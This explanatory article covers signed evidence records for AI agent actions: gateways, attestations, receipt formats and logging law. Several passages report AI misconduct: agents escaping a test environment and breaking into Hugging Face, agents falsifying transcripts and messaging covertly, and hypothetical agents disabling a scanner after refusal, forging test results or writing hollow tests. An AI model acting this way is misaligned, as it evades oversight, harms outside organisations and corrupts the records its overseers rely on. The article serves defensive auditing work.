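# Attestation chains for AI agent actions: how the evidence behind each decision is recorded, verified and counted

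## What an agent's evidence record is for

An attestation chain, or evidence chain, is a linked series of signed records showing what an AI agent did for an organisation, under which rule and on whose authority. Each entry, called an evidence record here and a receipt in many sources, covers one action and the decision behind it. The chain is meant to let someone who was not there, such as an auditor or a customer, check those facts later without trusting the agent or the company that runs it.

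Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, points out that institutions have long governed doctors, judges and financial officers by requiring evidence when they act, rather than by monitoring how they think. A prescription for a controlled drug needs a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence, and a separate authority vouches for each. An evidence record applies the same approach to AI agents.

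### From a model's output to an effect in the world

A language model only produces text. An agent is a software system built on such a model that also takes actions through tools, such as deleting files, sending messages or making payments. The harness is the code that runs the model and looks in its output for tool calls, which are pieces of structured text that name an operation and give its arguments. The harness carries out the operation and returns the result to the model. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Hearsay* that the harness usually also records what happened during the run.

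An organisation that wants some control over what its agents do can add a gateway, a component that an agent's actions must pass through to take effect. An ordinary network gateway is too coarse because it can allow or block access to the payments system but does not limit which payments an agent makes. A gateway for agents has to check the arguments of each action.

Take an example from Salfeld-Nebgen. An agent has finished a new software feature and requests to deploy it to production, the live system that customers use. The organisation's policy allows this only if the automated tests passed and exercised at least 80% of the code, at least two reviewers approved the change and left no comment unresolved, and a security scan found no vulnerability rated high or critical. Salfeld-Nebgen has built a gateway for such requests as a proof of concept, and Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives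 for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, describe one that their company, Aurite AI, runs in a few private pilots. In outline, the request goes like this:

1. The model writes a tool call with the operation `deploy_to_production` and the release as its argument. So far there is only text.
2. The harness recognises the tool call and sends the request to the gateway.
3. The gateway establishes which agent is asking. Oswal and Cadeddu's takes the identity from the credential that secures the connection, and ignores any name the agent gives for itself.
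4. A policy engine, which is a program that applies written rules to stated facts, compares the request with the policy. If no rule permits the action, the answer is no.
5. If the answer is yes, the deployment can start. In Oswal and Cadeddu's design the agent receives the answer and proceeds by itself. In Salfeld-Nebgen's the agent has no power to deploy at all, and the gateway either runs the deployment or issues a narrow, signed permission for it.
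6. The deployment system replaces the running version, and customers get the new code.
7. The harness passes the outcome back to the model as more text, and the model picks its next step.

When the agent proceeds by itself at step 5, a record of the permission does not show that the permitted deployment happened. The agent might have crashed after receiving permission, or deployed something else.

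"Governance decision" has to cover both the decision to allow, refuse or escalate an action (pass it up, typically to a human) and the act that carries out that decision. Refusals belong in the record as much as approvals do, because a customer will want to know whether the system actually stopped an action. An agent can also make the decision, as when it approves an employee's request for access to a database. A governed action is any action that requires such a decision under the organisation's policy. The organisation judges which actions to govern, and Salfeld-Nebgen is explicit that the technology does not make that judgement.

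Oswal and Cadeddu explain why agents need special records even though companies have logged what their software does for decades. A reader of a conventional program's code can list every call it might make. An agent's model chooses each action and writes its arguments at the moment of the call, so nobody can find out afterwards what the agent did by reading its code. The action has to be recorded when it happens.

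### What a later reviewer asks

Suppose the new release breaks the checkout page overnight, and somebody has to establish the next morning how it got there. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, list five questions that an auditor must be able to answer. Applied to the release, they look like this:

| Question | What the reviewer needs for the release | How a thin record fails |
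| --- | --- | --- |
| What happened? | The exact version the agent deployed, and the settings | The log has a deployment call but not its arguments |
| In what context? | Earlier attempts, refusals, retries and human approvals | A refused first attempt is missing, so a retry looks like a clean run |
| Did it meet the policy? | The test, review and scan results at the time of the decision | There is no field for approvals |
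| Who was responsible? | The chain from the person who set the task to the program that deployed | Only the last program in the chain appears |
| Can the record be trusted? | Protection against changes after the fact | The entries sit in a table that the operator can edit |

Nian and colleagues allow three answers to the policy question: "complied", "violated" and "undecidable", which means that the record lacks a field the rule depends on. If the log has no field for approvals, for example, nobody can tell from it whether two reviewers approved the release, however many other events it holds. A missing field is easy to overlook when designing a log, since the log will look full.

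A record of a single request can be accurate and still omit the context a reviewer most needs. Suppose the gateway refused the release because of a failed security scan, and the agent then switched off the scanner's strictest rule and tried again. The second request would pass, but a record of that request alone would not show that the agent had switched off the rule after being refused.

Trust in the record comes last in the table, but the other four answers depend on it. If the operator could have changed the entries, even a complete and detailed account is no more reliable than the operator's word.

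### Hashes, signatures and attestations

Protection against changes starts with the hash, a short fingerprint calculated from content. The same content always gives the same fingerprint, and even the smallest change gives a completely different one. With the common hash function SHA-256, which produces 64 characters, the hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. Someone who noted down the hash of a release last week can therefore tell whether a file is still that release. A chain also uses hashes to make later edits visible, by including each record's hash in the next record. But a hash doesn't identify who calculated it, and anyone can calculate one, including a person who has just altered the file.

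A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a private key. The signer keeps this key secret and shares a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature for a particular message, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the message. In the release example, the test pipeline (the system that runs the automated tests) signs a message with the result: tests passed, 94.2% of the code exercised. If the agent changed 94.2 to 99 before delivering the message to the gateway, the check would fail, and the agent could not produce a new valid signature because it does not have the pipeline's private key.

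An attestation is a signed statement by a named party that a stated fact holds. In the pipeline's message, the party is the test pipeline and the fact is that the tests passed. A signature alone doesn't make something an attestation, since one can also sign a photograph or a random number without making a claim about the world. As Salfeld-Nebgen notes, the gateway can verify that the pipeline signed the result but not that the result is true. If an attacker steals the pipeline's key, forged results will pass every check.

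### Who wrote the record

An ordinary log is a file or database that a program adds lines to as it runs, and its operator can usually edit it. Oswal and Cadeddu object that with such logs, one party writes, stores and displays the record of its own behaviour. This is fine for finding bugs but not much use in a dispute about that party's behaviour.

The usual remedy is to make the log harder to change. Nian and colleagues rank the options from no protection, to a log that only allows additions, to entries linked by hashes, to entries with signatures. Each step is an improvement, but the scale leaves out who holds the signing key, which makes a large difference. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that in their own product, an operator with access to both the database and the signing key could rewrite the history and sign it again, and only someone who had kept an earlier copy could show that this had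 happened.

Protecting a record against later changes does not help if the entry was false to begin with. Dai and colleagues tested this on aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to its harness, then made the harness falsify its own record as it ran. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

For the release, then, the words "tests passed" can have quite different weight:

- In an ordinary log, they are the operator's word, and the operator can change them tomorrow.
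- In a record that the operator has signed, they are still the operator's word, but nobody without the key can alter them unnoticed.
- In an attestation from the test pipeline, they are the word of another party, which the agent and its harness could not have made up.

How much the last of these is worth depends on who is evaluating it. To a manager inside the company, the test pipeline and the deployment agent are separate systems under separate teams, but a customer may reasonably see one company vouching for itself twice. Salfeld-Nebgen treats the independence of the attesting parties as an assumption the whole design rests on, and cryptography cannot provide that independence.

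Current practice is mostly at the bottom of this ladder. Dai and colleagues used a language model to audit sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and found none. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept an append-only log written by the framework itself. The model cited a file and line for each verdict. A model from a second vendor also found no such record and agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts. Human annotators did not check this property, so the exact split deserves some caution, but the overall result is clear.

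### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the entire intrusion and that the company did not know which model was behind it. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. It had been testing their hacking ability in what it believed was an isolated environment, and they had escaped and looked for the test's solutions.

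The case is useful because investigators had to answer the reviewer's questions from whatever logs they could find. Hugging Face had not authorised the agents, so none of their actions there were governed, and no evidence record would have kept them out.

Even the first question, what happened, has only a partial answer. The disclosure of 16 July described an analysis of the "full attacker action log", with more than 17,000 events. Eleven days later, Hugging Face published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes the record more cautiously, as about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July "that we were able to recover". These came from "some of the agent logs", which Hugging Face had retrieved from an outside machine that the agents used as a base.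 The widely quoted number therefore covers only recovered actions, and the true total is unknown.

The agents also had administrator rights on that outside machine, which makes it a poor place to keep a trustworthy record. Hugging Face could check the recovered actions against its own platform's logs, and that comparison supports the account more than the number of entries does. The number of entries also made the timeline hard to rebuild. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company as saying that doing this by hand "was impractical", and Hugging Face used an AI model instead.

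Establishing responsibility took longer, and neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face could have done it from its own records alone. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI connected it to its own agents only on 20 July. An internal alert on 19 July had set off an investigation, and OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the address of an OpenAI server.

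Roughly 700 agents joined the attack that early reports attributed to "the agent", according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff of the evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research worked on the investigation at OpenAI's premises. They had far better access than Hugging Face, including about 1,300 transcripts with the models' reasoning, but still found that a small fraction of the activity was missing from their data. They also concluded that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, whereas OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

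Companies that sell record-keeping have used the incident to promote their products. Infosecurity Magazine quotes OPAQUE, which develops a specification for hardware-backed agent records, as saying that written policies and sandbox settings do not prove which controls stayed in force. That is correct. Signed records on OpenAI's side might well have shortened the search for whoever was responsible, but staff would still have needed the judgement to act on them. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious network scanning. OpenAI's responders traced it to agents in the same kind of test that were using a shared software store to pass each other messages, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

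## What the record of one action contains

Hugging Face's investigators had to work with whatever their logs happened to contain. The designer of an evidence record can plan ahead, but has to choose the fields before anyone knows what a reviewer will ask. For the software release in the earlier example, a record could look like this, with shortened hashes:

```json
{
  "record_id": "release-000418",
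  "trace_id": "run-7f31",
  "agent": { "id": "release-agent", "version": "2.4.1", "model": "model-2026-09" },
  "principal": { "task_set_by": "user:mbauer", "accountable": "team:checkout" },
  "tool": "deploy_to_production",
  "arguments": { "service": "checkout", "release": "sha256:9b41...", "traffic_percent": 100 },
  "input_hash": "sha256:c07d...",
  "output_hash": "sha256:52ea...",
  "policy": { "name": "production-release", "version": 7, "digest": "sha256:e3f8..." },
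  "checks": { "tests": "sha256:1d90...", "scan": "sha256:aa27..." },
  "approval": "sha256:6c5b...",
  "decision": "allow",
  "reason_code": "all_conditions_met",
  "decided_at": "2026-11-30T21:14:07Z",
  "finished_at": "2026-11-30T21:16:52Z",
  "sequence": 418,
  "previous_record": "sha256:08d3...",
  "signature": { "key": "release-gateway-3", "value": "7ae1..." }
}
```

No standard prescribes this layout, but most of its fields have counterparts in AEGIS (2026), a draft specification for the identity and records of AI agents. AEGIS lists fourteen fields, thirteen of them mandatory, and also requires a record for refused actions.

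### The fields one by one

`agent` identifies the program that made the request, with its version and the model it used. Without the version, a team that has since replaced the model can't tell whether a failure came from the old agent or would happen again with the new one. `principal` identifies the employee who set the task and the team that is accountable for the result. Agents can hand work to other agents, so AEGIS requires the whole chain from the program that acted to the accountable party.

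The `tool` and `arguments` fields describe the action, and the tool's name alone is rarely enough. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for securing agents that manage servers, gives the example of a tool that sets how many copies of a service run. Using it is routine unless the argument is 0, which shuts the service down. In the release record, `deploy_to_production` shows that something went live, but only the hash in `release` identifies the version.

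Some material is too large to copy into the record, so the record stores hashes of it instead. In this example, `input_hash` covers the configuration files that came with the request, and `output_hash` covers the deployment system's full response. A reviewer who has the files and the response can use the hashes to check that they are the originals. If the operator has deleted them, the reviewer can't recover them from the hashes.

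The version number in `policy` is only a label, since somebody could edit the rules and still call them version 7. The digest, or hash, ties the record to the exact text. Farley (2026) proposes in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* that organisations publish their policy files and the method for computing the digest, so that outsiders can recompute it. An organisation that doesn't want to publish its security rules can give the files to an auditor privately.

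`checks` and `approval` hold hashes of the attestations behind the decision: the test and scan results, and the reviewers' approval. `decision` is the gateway's answer, and `reason_code` is a fixed term for the rule that settled the request, not the model's reason for making it. A sample record in AEGIS shows how detailed a good reason field can be. An agent that monitors security requests the network traffic of a machine outside its assigned part of the network. The record lists three checks in order: the agent's permission and stated purpose pass, and the rule about network segments fails. A reviewer can see that the agent had a valid permission but asked for the wrong machine, which calls for a different fix than a missing permission would.

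Both times come from the gateway's clock, so they are only as reliable as the gateway. `sequence` and `previous_record` fix the record's place in the chain. `signature` covers all the other fields. AEGIS requires this because anyone could change an unsigned field unnoticed. It also requires that the governance system, not the agent, control the signing key.

The record contains the result, so the gateway can complete it only after the deployment. If the gateway crashed after the deployment but before completing the record, the new version would be live without a record. AEGIS tells gateways to refuse any action they cannot record, which works only if the record exists before the action starts. But it also recommends putting the outcome in that same record, which nobody may change once it exists, and it doesn't explain how to do both.

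A proposal on the website of the IETF (the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet) pairs a "Permit" with a "Closure Record". The Permit holds a hash of the request the system authorised, and the Closure Record adds a hash of the request the system then sent. If the hashes differ, the agent had permission for a different request from the one sent.

### The five-part verdict and the missing field

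Nian and colleagues turn the reviewer's five questions into a five-part verdict, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action, c is its context, ν is the result under a stated policy (either "comply" or "violate"), r is the responsible component or chain of components, and σ is the protection of the record against changes. All five parts are necessary, and any one can be missing while the other four are in order. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet produced such a verdict from start to finish for a real system.

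The third part is where a missing field does the most damage, and they prove a small proposition about it. Let F be the set of fields that a policy depends on, and let R be the set of fields that a reviewer can recover from all the relevant entries together. If some field f is in F but not in R, the policy is undecidable from the record. The proof takes two lines:

1. To decide the policy, the reviewer needs every field in F, so every field in F must also be in R.
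2. The field f is in F but not in R, so the reviewer cannot decide the policy.

Checking the policy "deployment requires prior approval" requires evidence of the deployment, its time, an approval of the same version, and the time of that approval. Suppose a log records a thousand deployments and their times but has no field for approvals. The log would be identical whether reviewers approved a given release before it was deployed or nobody approved it at all, so either verdict, "complied" or "violated", would be wrong in one of those cases. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses this kind of argument to prove more general limits on what records can support.

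The same gap makes it impossible to check any other rule about approvals, such as a rule that the approver must not be the author of the change or that an approval expires after a day. If no other record shows the missing value, later analysis cannot recover it.

Nian and colleagues say that the result is not deep, and the first line of the proof is close to a definition. The proposition is also slightly too strict. The release policy has several conditions, so if the record shows that the security scan failed, the release violated the policy whatever the reviewers did, and the missing approval field doesn't matter. The proposition holds if F contains only the fields that the reviewer needs for the case at hand.

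A designer should also distinguish an empty field from an absent one. If the gateway signs a record with `"approval": null`, it records that it looked for an approval and found none. If the field is missing, the gateway might never have looked. Farley's format has a similar ambiguity. The first receipt in a chain must omit the link to a previous receipt, but a receipt that belongs to no chain also lacks that link, so its absence could mean either.

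All of this concerns what Nian and colleagues call structural policies, which are rules that a program can check, such as "Two reviewers must approve." The rule "The agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer" is not structural, because a reviewer has to interpret the text of each message, and no list of fields is enough to decide whether the agent complied. Nian and colleagues leave such rules as an open problem.

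### Where to capture the record

The contents of a record also depend on which component writes it. There are three obvious candidates: the agent, the harness and the gateway.

An agent can keep its own record, for instance by writing a line to a file after each step. It has the best access to what the model read and planned, but it learns an action's effect only from the result the harness passes back, and a misbehaving agent can leave steps out. AEGIS does not accept an agent's own log as a substitute for an evidence record.

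The harness handles every tool call and result, including calls it refuses before they reach a gateway, but it can record little of what happens inside a tool. For example, if the model runs the command `make release`, the harness can log that command, but the script behind it might build, upload and deploy the software. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that checks in the agent's framework may miss some of these execution paths, and that systems which confine the running program can cover them. A harness can also write false entries from the start, as Dai and colleagues demonstrated with aider.

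A gateway receives the final arguments and makes or enforces the decision, so it is the natural place to record both. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* puts one between the agents and all their tool servers, and has it log every call with the decision. The gateway doesn't receive the documents that led the model to make the request, unless someone adds them. It also misses any action that takes another route. If the agent found a deployment password in a configuration file and used it directly, the gateway would log nothing, and someone reading the log would see no sign of a problem.

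Sirkkavaara (2026), in *The Vaara Receipt*, proposes an optional field to disclose this limit. The field identifies the gateway and the tools in its scope, and specifies that the record covers only calls that passed through that gateway. An absence of refusals then shows only that this gateway refused nothing; the agent may still have tried something forbidden through another route. The field doesn't make those routes visible, but a reader who knows nothing about the system's layout can learn from it that they may exist.

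It also matters whether a component measures a fact or copies it. In an example by Zhao, a mail gateway computes the hash of each attachment it delivers for an agent, so the hash does not depend on what the agent wrote in its own log. In the release record, the hash in `release` is among the arguments of the tool call. If the gateway copies it from there, the hash is the agent's statement about which version it is deploying, even though the gateway signed it. The deployment system could reveal a mismatch by computing the hash of the version it installs.

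For this kind of comparison, a reviewer has to know which entries in different logs belong to the same action. The `trace_id` links them, but each component has to pass it on. Farley's alternative is an optional hash of the agent's identifier, the type of action, the scope it requires and a timestamp, which two systems can compute separately. The hashes match only if both systems use the same timestamp, so they can't each take the time from their own clock. The hash also leaves out the action's arguments.

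#### What a check before every action costs

Capturing records this way might slow agents down or block legitimate work. Nian and colleagues report measurements of Aegis, a program that checks tool calls before they run. It appears to be unrelated to the AEGIS specification. Aegis extracts the text from a call's arguments, scans it for signs of danger and applies the organisation's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human. It also writes a signed record with the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision.

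| Test | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 48 attacks from a curated set, in seven categories | Aegis blocked all 48 before they took effect |
| 500 harmless calls, such as database queries and file reads | 1.2% false positives, or 6 calls |
| Added delay over 1,000 calls in a row | Median 8.3 ms; 95% of calls within 14.7 ms and 99% within 23.1 ms |

The delay is negligible next to the 1 to 30 seconds a language model typically takes to respond, so speed is not a good reason to leave out the check or the record. The false positives could be more of a nuisance, because at the same rate, an agent that makes 2,000 harmless calls a day would trigger about 24 false alarms that somebody has to deal with.

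The perfect score on attacks deserves less weight, because Nian and colleagues built Aegis themselves and 48 selected attacks are little evidence of how it would handle an attacker who studies the rules and writes something new. This matters less for record-keeping than for security, because Aegis can record a harmful call that it wrongly allows, and the error may make that record more valuable. The bigger shortcoming for a reviewer is in r, the responsibility part of the verdict. Aegis captures the program that made the call and its session, but not the full chain of people and agents behind it. Nian and colleagues also leave open how to capture that chain across frameworks that all describe events differently.

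### Turning a record into bytes

A signature covers a particular sequence of bytes, but a record is a set of named values, and there are many ways to write the same values down. These two lines have the same content:

```json
{"tool":"deploy_to_production","traffic_percent":100}
{ "traffic_percent": 100, "tool": "deploy_to_production" }
```

A program that reads JSON, the text format of these records, treats the two lines as equivalent, but they have different hashes, and a signature for the first fails on the second. This often happens in practice, for example when an auditor's software loads a record into a database and later writes it out with the fields in another order. The check then fails although nobody has tampered with the record, and an auditor who gets used to such failures will ignore one caused by tampering.

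Canonical serialisation solves this with fixed rules that allow only one way to write any content. Farley and Sirkkavaara both use the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), which sorts the fields by name, removes optional spaces and prescribes one form for each number and character. The signer applies these rules to the unsigned record and signs the resulting bytes. The verifier removes the signature from the received record, applies the same rules and checks the signature against the result. The record can be sent in any layout because both sides rebuild the same bytes.

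A program that only sorts the fields will pass every test with plain English text but fail on a name like André. JCS keeps é as it is, which takes two bytes in the usual encoding, while many JSON programs write it as the six characters `\u00e9`. Sirkkavaara includes a test record with the characters é, Ü, ï and €.

The signer and the verifier also have to agree on which part of the record is signed. Farley's draft allows two layouts, an older flat one and a newer one that separates the content from the signature, and the signed bytes differ between them. A verifier that applies the wrong rule rejects genuine receipts. Omitting a field also produces different bytes from setting it to `null`.

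Policy digests can have a similar problem. If a program joins all the policy files before hashing them, two files containing "ab" and "c" produce the same digest as two containing "a" and "bc", since both pairs become "abc". Farley therefore hashes each file separately and then hashes the list of file names and digests.

Most mistakes of this kind lead to false alarms, but some are dangerous. If a record contained the field `decision` twice, once with "deny" and once with "allow", one program might use the first value and another the last. The reviewer and the gateway could then read opposite decisions from a record with a valid signature. JCS forbids repeated field names for this reason, but only software that enforces the rule is safe.

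An organisation can avoid canonicalisation by keeping the exact bytes it signed. JSON Web Signature, a widely used web standard, takes roughly this approach and encodes the original text as a block of letters and digits, but people must decode the record before they can read or search it.

### Two proposed formats

Farley's receipt and the Vaara receipt are both described in Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the IETF. Both drafts are individual submissions with no official standing, and each expires after six months unless its author renews it. Sirkkavaara's June 2026 version expires on 29 December 2026, and Farley's August 2026 version expires on 2 March 2027. Each author is affiliated with the project behind the format, so the drafts are also product descriptions to some extent.

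Farley defines several types of receipt, and the one for access decisions fits the release best. Sirkkavaara defines a common envelope and a set of profiles that each add the details for a particular use. The relevant profiles here are those for governance decisions and for authorisation.

| Field in the release record | Farley | Sirkkavaara |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent and version | Optional trust level of the agent; no version | Agent's identifier, inside a hash; no version |
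| Principal | No field | Identifier of the customer account |
| Tool | Name, mandatory | Name, or type of action |
| Arguments | Draft forbids raw arguments; optional hash | Hash |
| Output | Optional hash | Hash of the state that the action is supposed to produce |
| Policy | Optional digest that an outsider can recompute | Policy identifier |
| Decision | Allow, deny, limit the rate, or require approval | Allow or block, in the authorisation profile |
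| Reason | Optional code | Code, with a risk score and thresholds |
| Checks and approval | Optional list; each entry can have its own signature from another party | Hash of an evidence record, which can include the hash of a signed permission |
| Time | Issuer's clock | Issuer's clock, plus optional timestamps from outside |
| Position in the chain | Optional hash of the previous receipt | Link to what came before; optional sequence number and running count |
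| Signature | Ed25519 as the basic method | ES256 as the basic method |

Because the fields marked "optional" in Farley's column can be left out, the smallest valid receipt for a decision has only five fields besides the signature: receipt type, time, issuer, tool and decision. For the release, such a receipt would show that the gateway allowed a call to `deploy_to_production` at 21:14, but not which agent asked, which version it deployed, which policy applied or whether anyone approved. By the missing-field argument, the policy on prior approval is undecidable from this receipt, even if the signature is sound. A company can truthfully advertise receipts in this format and still be unable to answer most of a reviewer's questions.

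The formats differ most on how they treat arguments. Reviewers need the arguments because they determine an action's effect, but they can also contain customers' names, passwords or business secrets, which are ill-suited to a signed record that many parties keep for years. AEGIS puts the complete arguments into the record and requires access controls. Sirkkavaara keeps only a hash, so that an operator can publish the receipt and give the arguments to an auditor separately. Farley's draft forbids raw arguments and allows a hash of the tool's input, yet it also permits a preview of the first 256 characters of that input, which for a short call would include all of the arguments.

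A hash gives weak protection to arguments that are easy to guess. Suppose a receipt covers a payment to a known supplier and hides only the amount. There are 100 million possible amounts up to a million euros, counted in cents, and an ordinary computer can hash them all within minutes to find the match. Sirkkavaara's formula for the arguments includes no secret value to prevent this. Farley has an optional mode that prevents it by adding at least 16 random bytes, known as a salt, to each field before hashing it. The operator can later reveal a single field with its salt and keep the others hidden. This mode seems better for small or predictable values, though the operator must also store the salts safely.

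A reader verifying a Vaara receipt has to recompute the hash of the evidence record as well as check the signature, because the signature covers the hash but not the record itself. If someone changed the evidence and left the signed part alone, the signature would still be valid, but the recomputed hash would no longer match the signed one. Sirkkavaara's draft includes a test in which an attacker relabels an irreversible action as harmless in this way.

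For the release, Farley's policy digest is the better design because an outsider can check it against the actual rules. Sirkkavaara's authorisation profile handles the arguments better because it always includes their hash. Neither receipt has a field for the agent's version or the person who set the task, so an organisation that wants the complete record described at the start of this section would have to add both.

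### What laws and standards require

Article 12 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help monitor it after it goes on sale and while it is in use.

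The requirement is not in force yet. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed it:

- From 2 December 2027, it applies to systems that are high-risk because of their use, which Annex III of the Act lists. Recruitment is an example.
- From 2 August 2028, it applies to AI in products that fall under the safety laws in Annex I, such as toys.

A system already on the market by its date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

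An agent that screens job applicants would count as high-risk, but one that deploys a shop's checkout page probably would not. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't require anything like a full evidence record. It sets minimum log contents for only one use, remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Recording who verified the result is close to having an approval field. For all other high-risk systems, the article states the purposes of logging but doesn't specify which fields to record.

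Two technical standards are meant to fill in the details, and Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that neither was final:

- ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging in AI systems. Zhao found it at the final-draft stage, in a formal vote that began on 28 August 2026. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body, already lists it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026, but the European version still has the prefix of a final draft.
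- prEN 18229-1 is a European draft written for the AI Act. According to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, it went out for comment on 28 May 2026, with publication planned for May 2027. Zhao found it listed as "under approval" in late September.

If the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow the standard are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. CEN lists prEN 18229-1 as not yet cited.

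The European draft is mainly about hazards. Its examples of events include changes in sensor readings, accuracy and security status. If a harm is irreversible, the operator has to keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. Such a log can show whether a system worked as its maker intended, but not necessarily whether anyone had authorised a particular action. The draft also counts an expected change that fails to happen as an event, which could include a missing approval. It defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", whereas most writers on evidence chains use the word only for protection against later changes, so a supplier who promises integrity may not be offering both.

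The closest document to an official list of fields for agents is AIMS (AI Identity Management System), an IETF draft on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permissions. According to IDPro's *Assembly Required*, it started as a personal draft and treats agents like any other running software, so that existing identity standards can cover them. An IETF working group has since adopted it, which gives it more weight than the two receipt formats, but it is still unfinished and creates no legal duty.

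Zhao found that the September 2026 version of AIMS requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven fields. These include the action that the agent requested but not the arguments that set its effect, such as the recipient of an email. OWASP, a software security non-profit, does ask for the arguments in its guidance, and Zhao proposes adding them to the AIMS minimum. Until that happens, an organisation can meet the minimum and still be unable to tell from those records whether the version it deployed was the one its reviewers approved.

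## Evidence that an action was permitted before it ran

The `checks` and `approval` fields of the release record hold hashes of evidence that must exist before the deployment starts. Someone must produce that evidence, tie it to this release and compare it with the policy. Salfeld-Nebgen proposes a procedure in which the agent collects signed statements and delivers them to the gateway but can't write them itself. The procedure starts when the agent asks to act, and it doesn't restrict how the agent plans before then.

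### From a declared intent to a permission

1. The agent declares its intent, here `deploy_to_production`. The gateway answers with a random identifier for this request, such as `int-7f3a`, and a list of the attestations it requires. An organisation can add a requirement to the list without changing the agent.
2. The agent contacts each attester on the list. The attester looks up the facts in its own system and signs them together with the identifier, its own name and an expiry time.
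3. The agent submits the attestations. The gateway checks each signature against a public key it already has, and then checks that the identifiers match, that nothing has expired and that no attestation is missing.
4. The gateway applies the policy to the attested facts. The policy is a fixed set of rules, so the same facts always lead to the same answer and a reviewer can repeat the evaluation later.
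5. If the policy permits the action, the gateway either carries it out or issues a signed permission for this action alone. It logs the decision together with the original attestations.

The release needs three attesters. The middle column of this table shows facts that would let it through:

| Attester | Attested facts | Policy condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test pipeline | Tests passed, with 94.2% of the code exercised | Tests passed, with at least 80% exercised |
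| Code-review system | 2 approvals, 0 unresolved comments | At least 2 approvals, no unresolved comments |
| Security scanner | 0 critical and 0 high vulnerabilities | None of either |

The gateway permits the deployment only if every condition holds. If the review system attests a single approval, its attestation is valid and passes all the checks in step 3, and the policy then refuses the release. Other requests fail before the gateway even looks at the policy:

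| What the agent does | Why the gateway refuses |
| --- | --- |
| Changes the test coverage from 71% to 91% | The pipeline's signature no longer matches |
| Replays the scan result from a deployment a few minutes earlier | The result carries the earlier deployment's identifier |
| Borrows the approvals from another agent's request | They carry the other request's identifier |
| Submits at 12:06 an attestation that expired at 12:05 | It is out of date, even if the facts still hold |
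| Leaves out the security scan | A required attestation is missing |

The agent can't correct an identifier or an expiry time, because both are inside the part that the attester signed.

Salfeld-Nebgen's proof of concept shows that these parts work together, but his paper reports no attack tests or timings, and the published example has two gaps. None of the listed checks marks an identifier as used, so an agent might submit the same evidence twice within a few minutes and deploy twice. The pipeline's sample attestation also contains no hash of the release. If the pipeline tested one version and the reviewers approved another, a release could meet all the conditions without having been both tested and reviewed. To prevent this, each attester should sign the hash of the version it checked, and the policy should compare those hashes with the hash of the version in the request.

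#### True signatures on wrong facts

Requiring several attesters limits the damage if one of them signs a false statement. Someone who steals the pipeline's key can fake test results but still needs two approvals from the review system, provided the gateway accepts approval statements only from that system. The protection disappears if one administrator controls all three keys.

Facts can also change between the check and the action. If researchers publish a new vulnerability at 12:03, a scan from 12:00 that is valid until 12:05 will still let the release through at 12:04. Salfeld-Nebgen suggests short expiry times for facts that can change abruptly, or another check immediately before execution. A test result for a fixed version can stay valid longer than a scan result, which can become outdated whenever someone discovers a new flaw.

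The policy may be wrong, and signing the evidence will not reveal that. An agent that writes its own tests could write ones that run 80% of the code without checking any results. The pipeline would then correctly attest that the tests passed, and the policy would permit a release that nobody had meaningfully tested. Salfeld-Nebgen leaves the correctness of the policy to the organisation. He also concedes that collecting evidence from several services takes time and engineering work, which may be too much for routine actions.

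### When one action depends on another

The gateway's signed receipt for a finished action can serve as evidence for the next one. In Salfeld-Nebgen's medical example, the policy requires a receipt for an earlier governed action, `release_medical_records`, before an agent can prescribe a drug to a patient who has transferred from another provider. A software company could similarly require a receipt for deployment to a test environment before allowing deployment to production.

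A receipt for an earlier action belongs to an earlier request, so the gateway can't apply its usual rule that all identifiers must match. Salfeld-Nebgen doesn't explain what replaces that rule. His sample policy checks only that the release of records has the status "executed", and a real policy would also have to check that the records belong to this patient.

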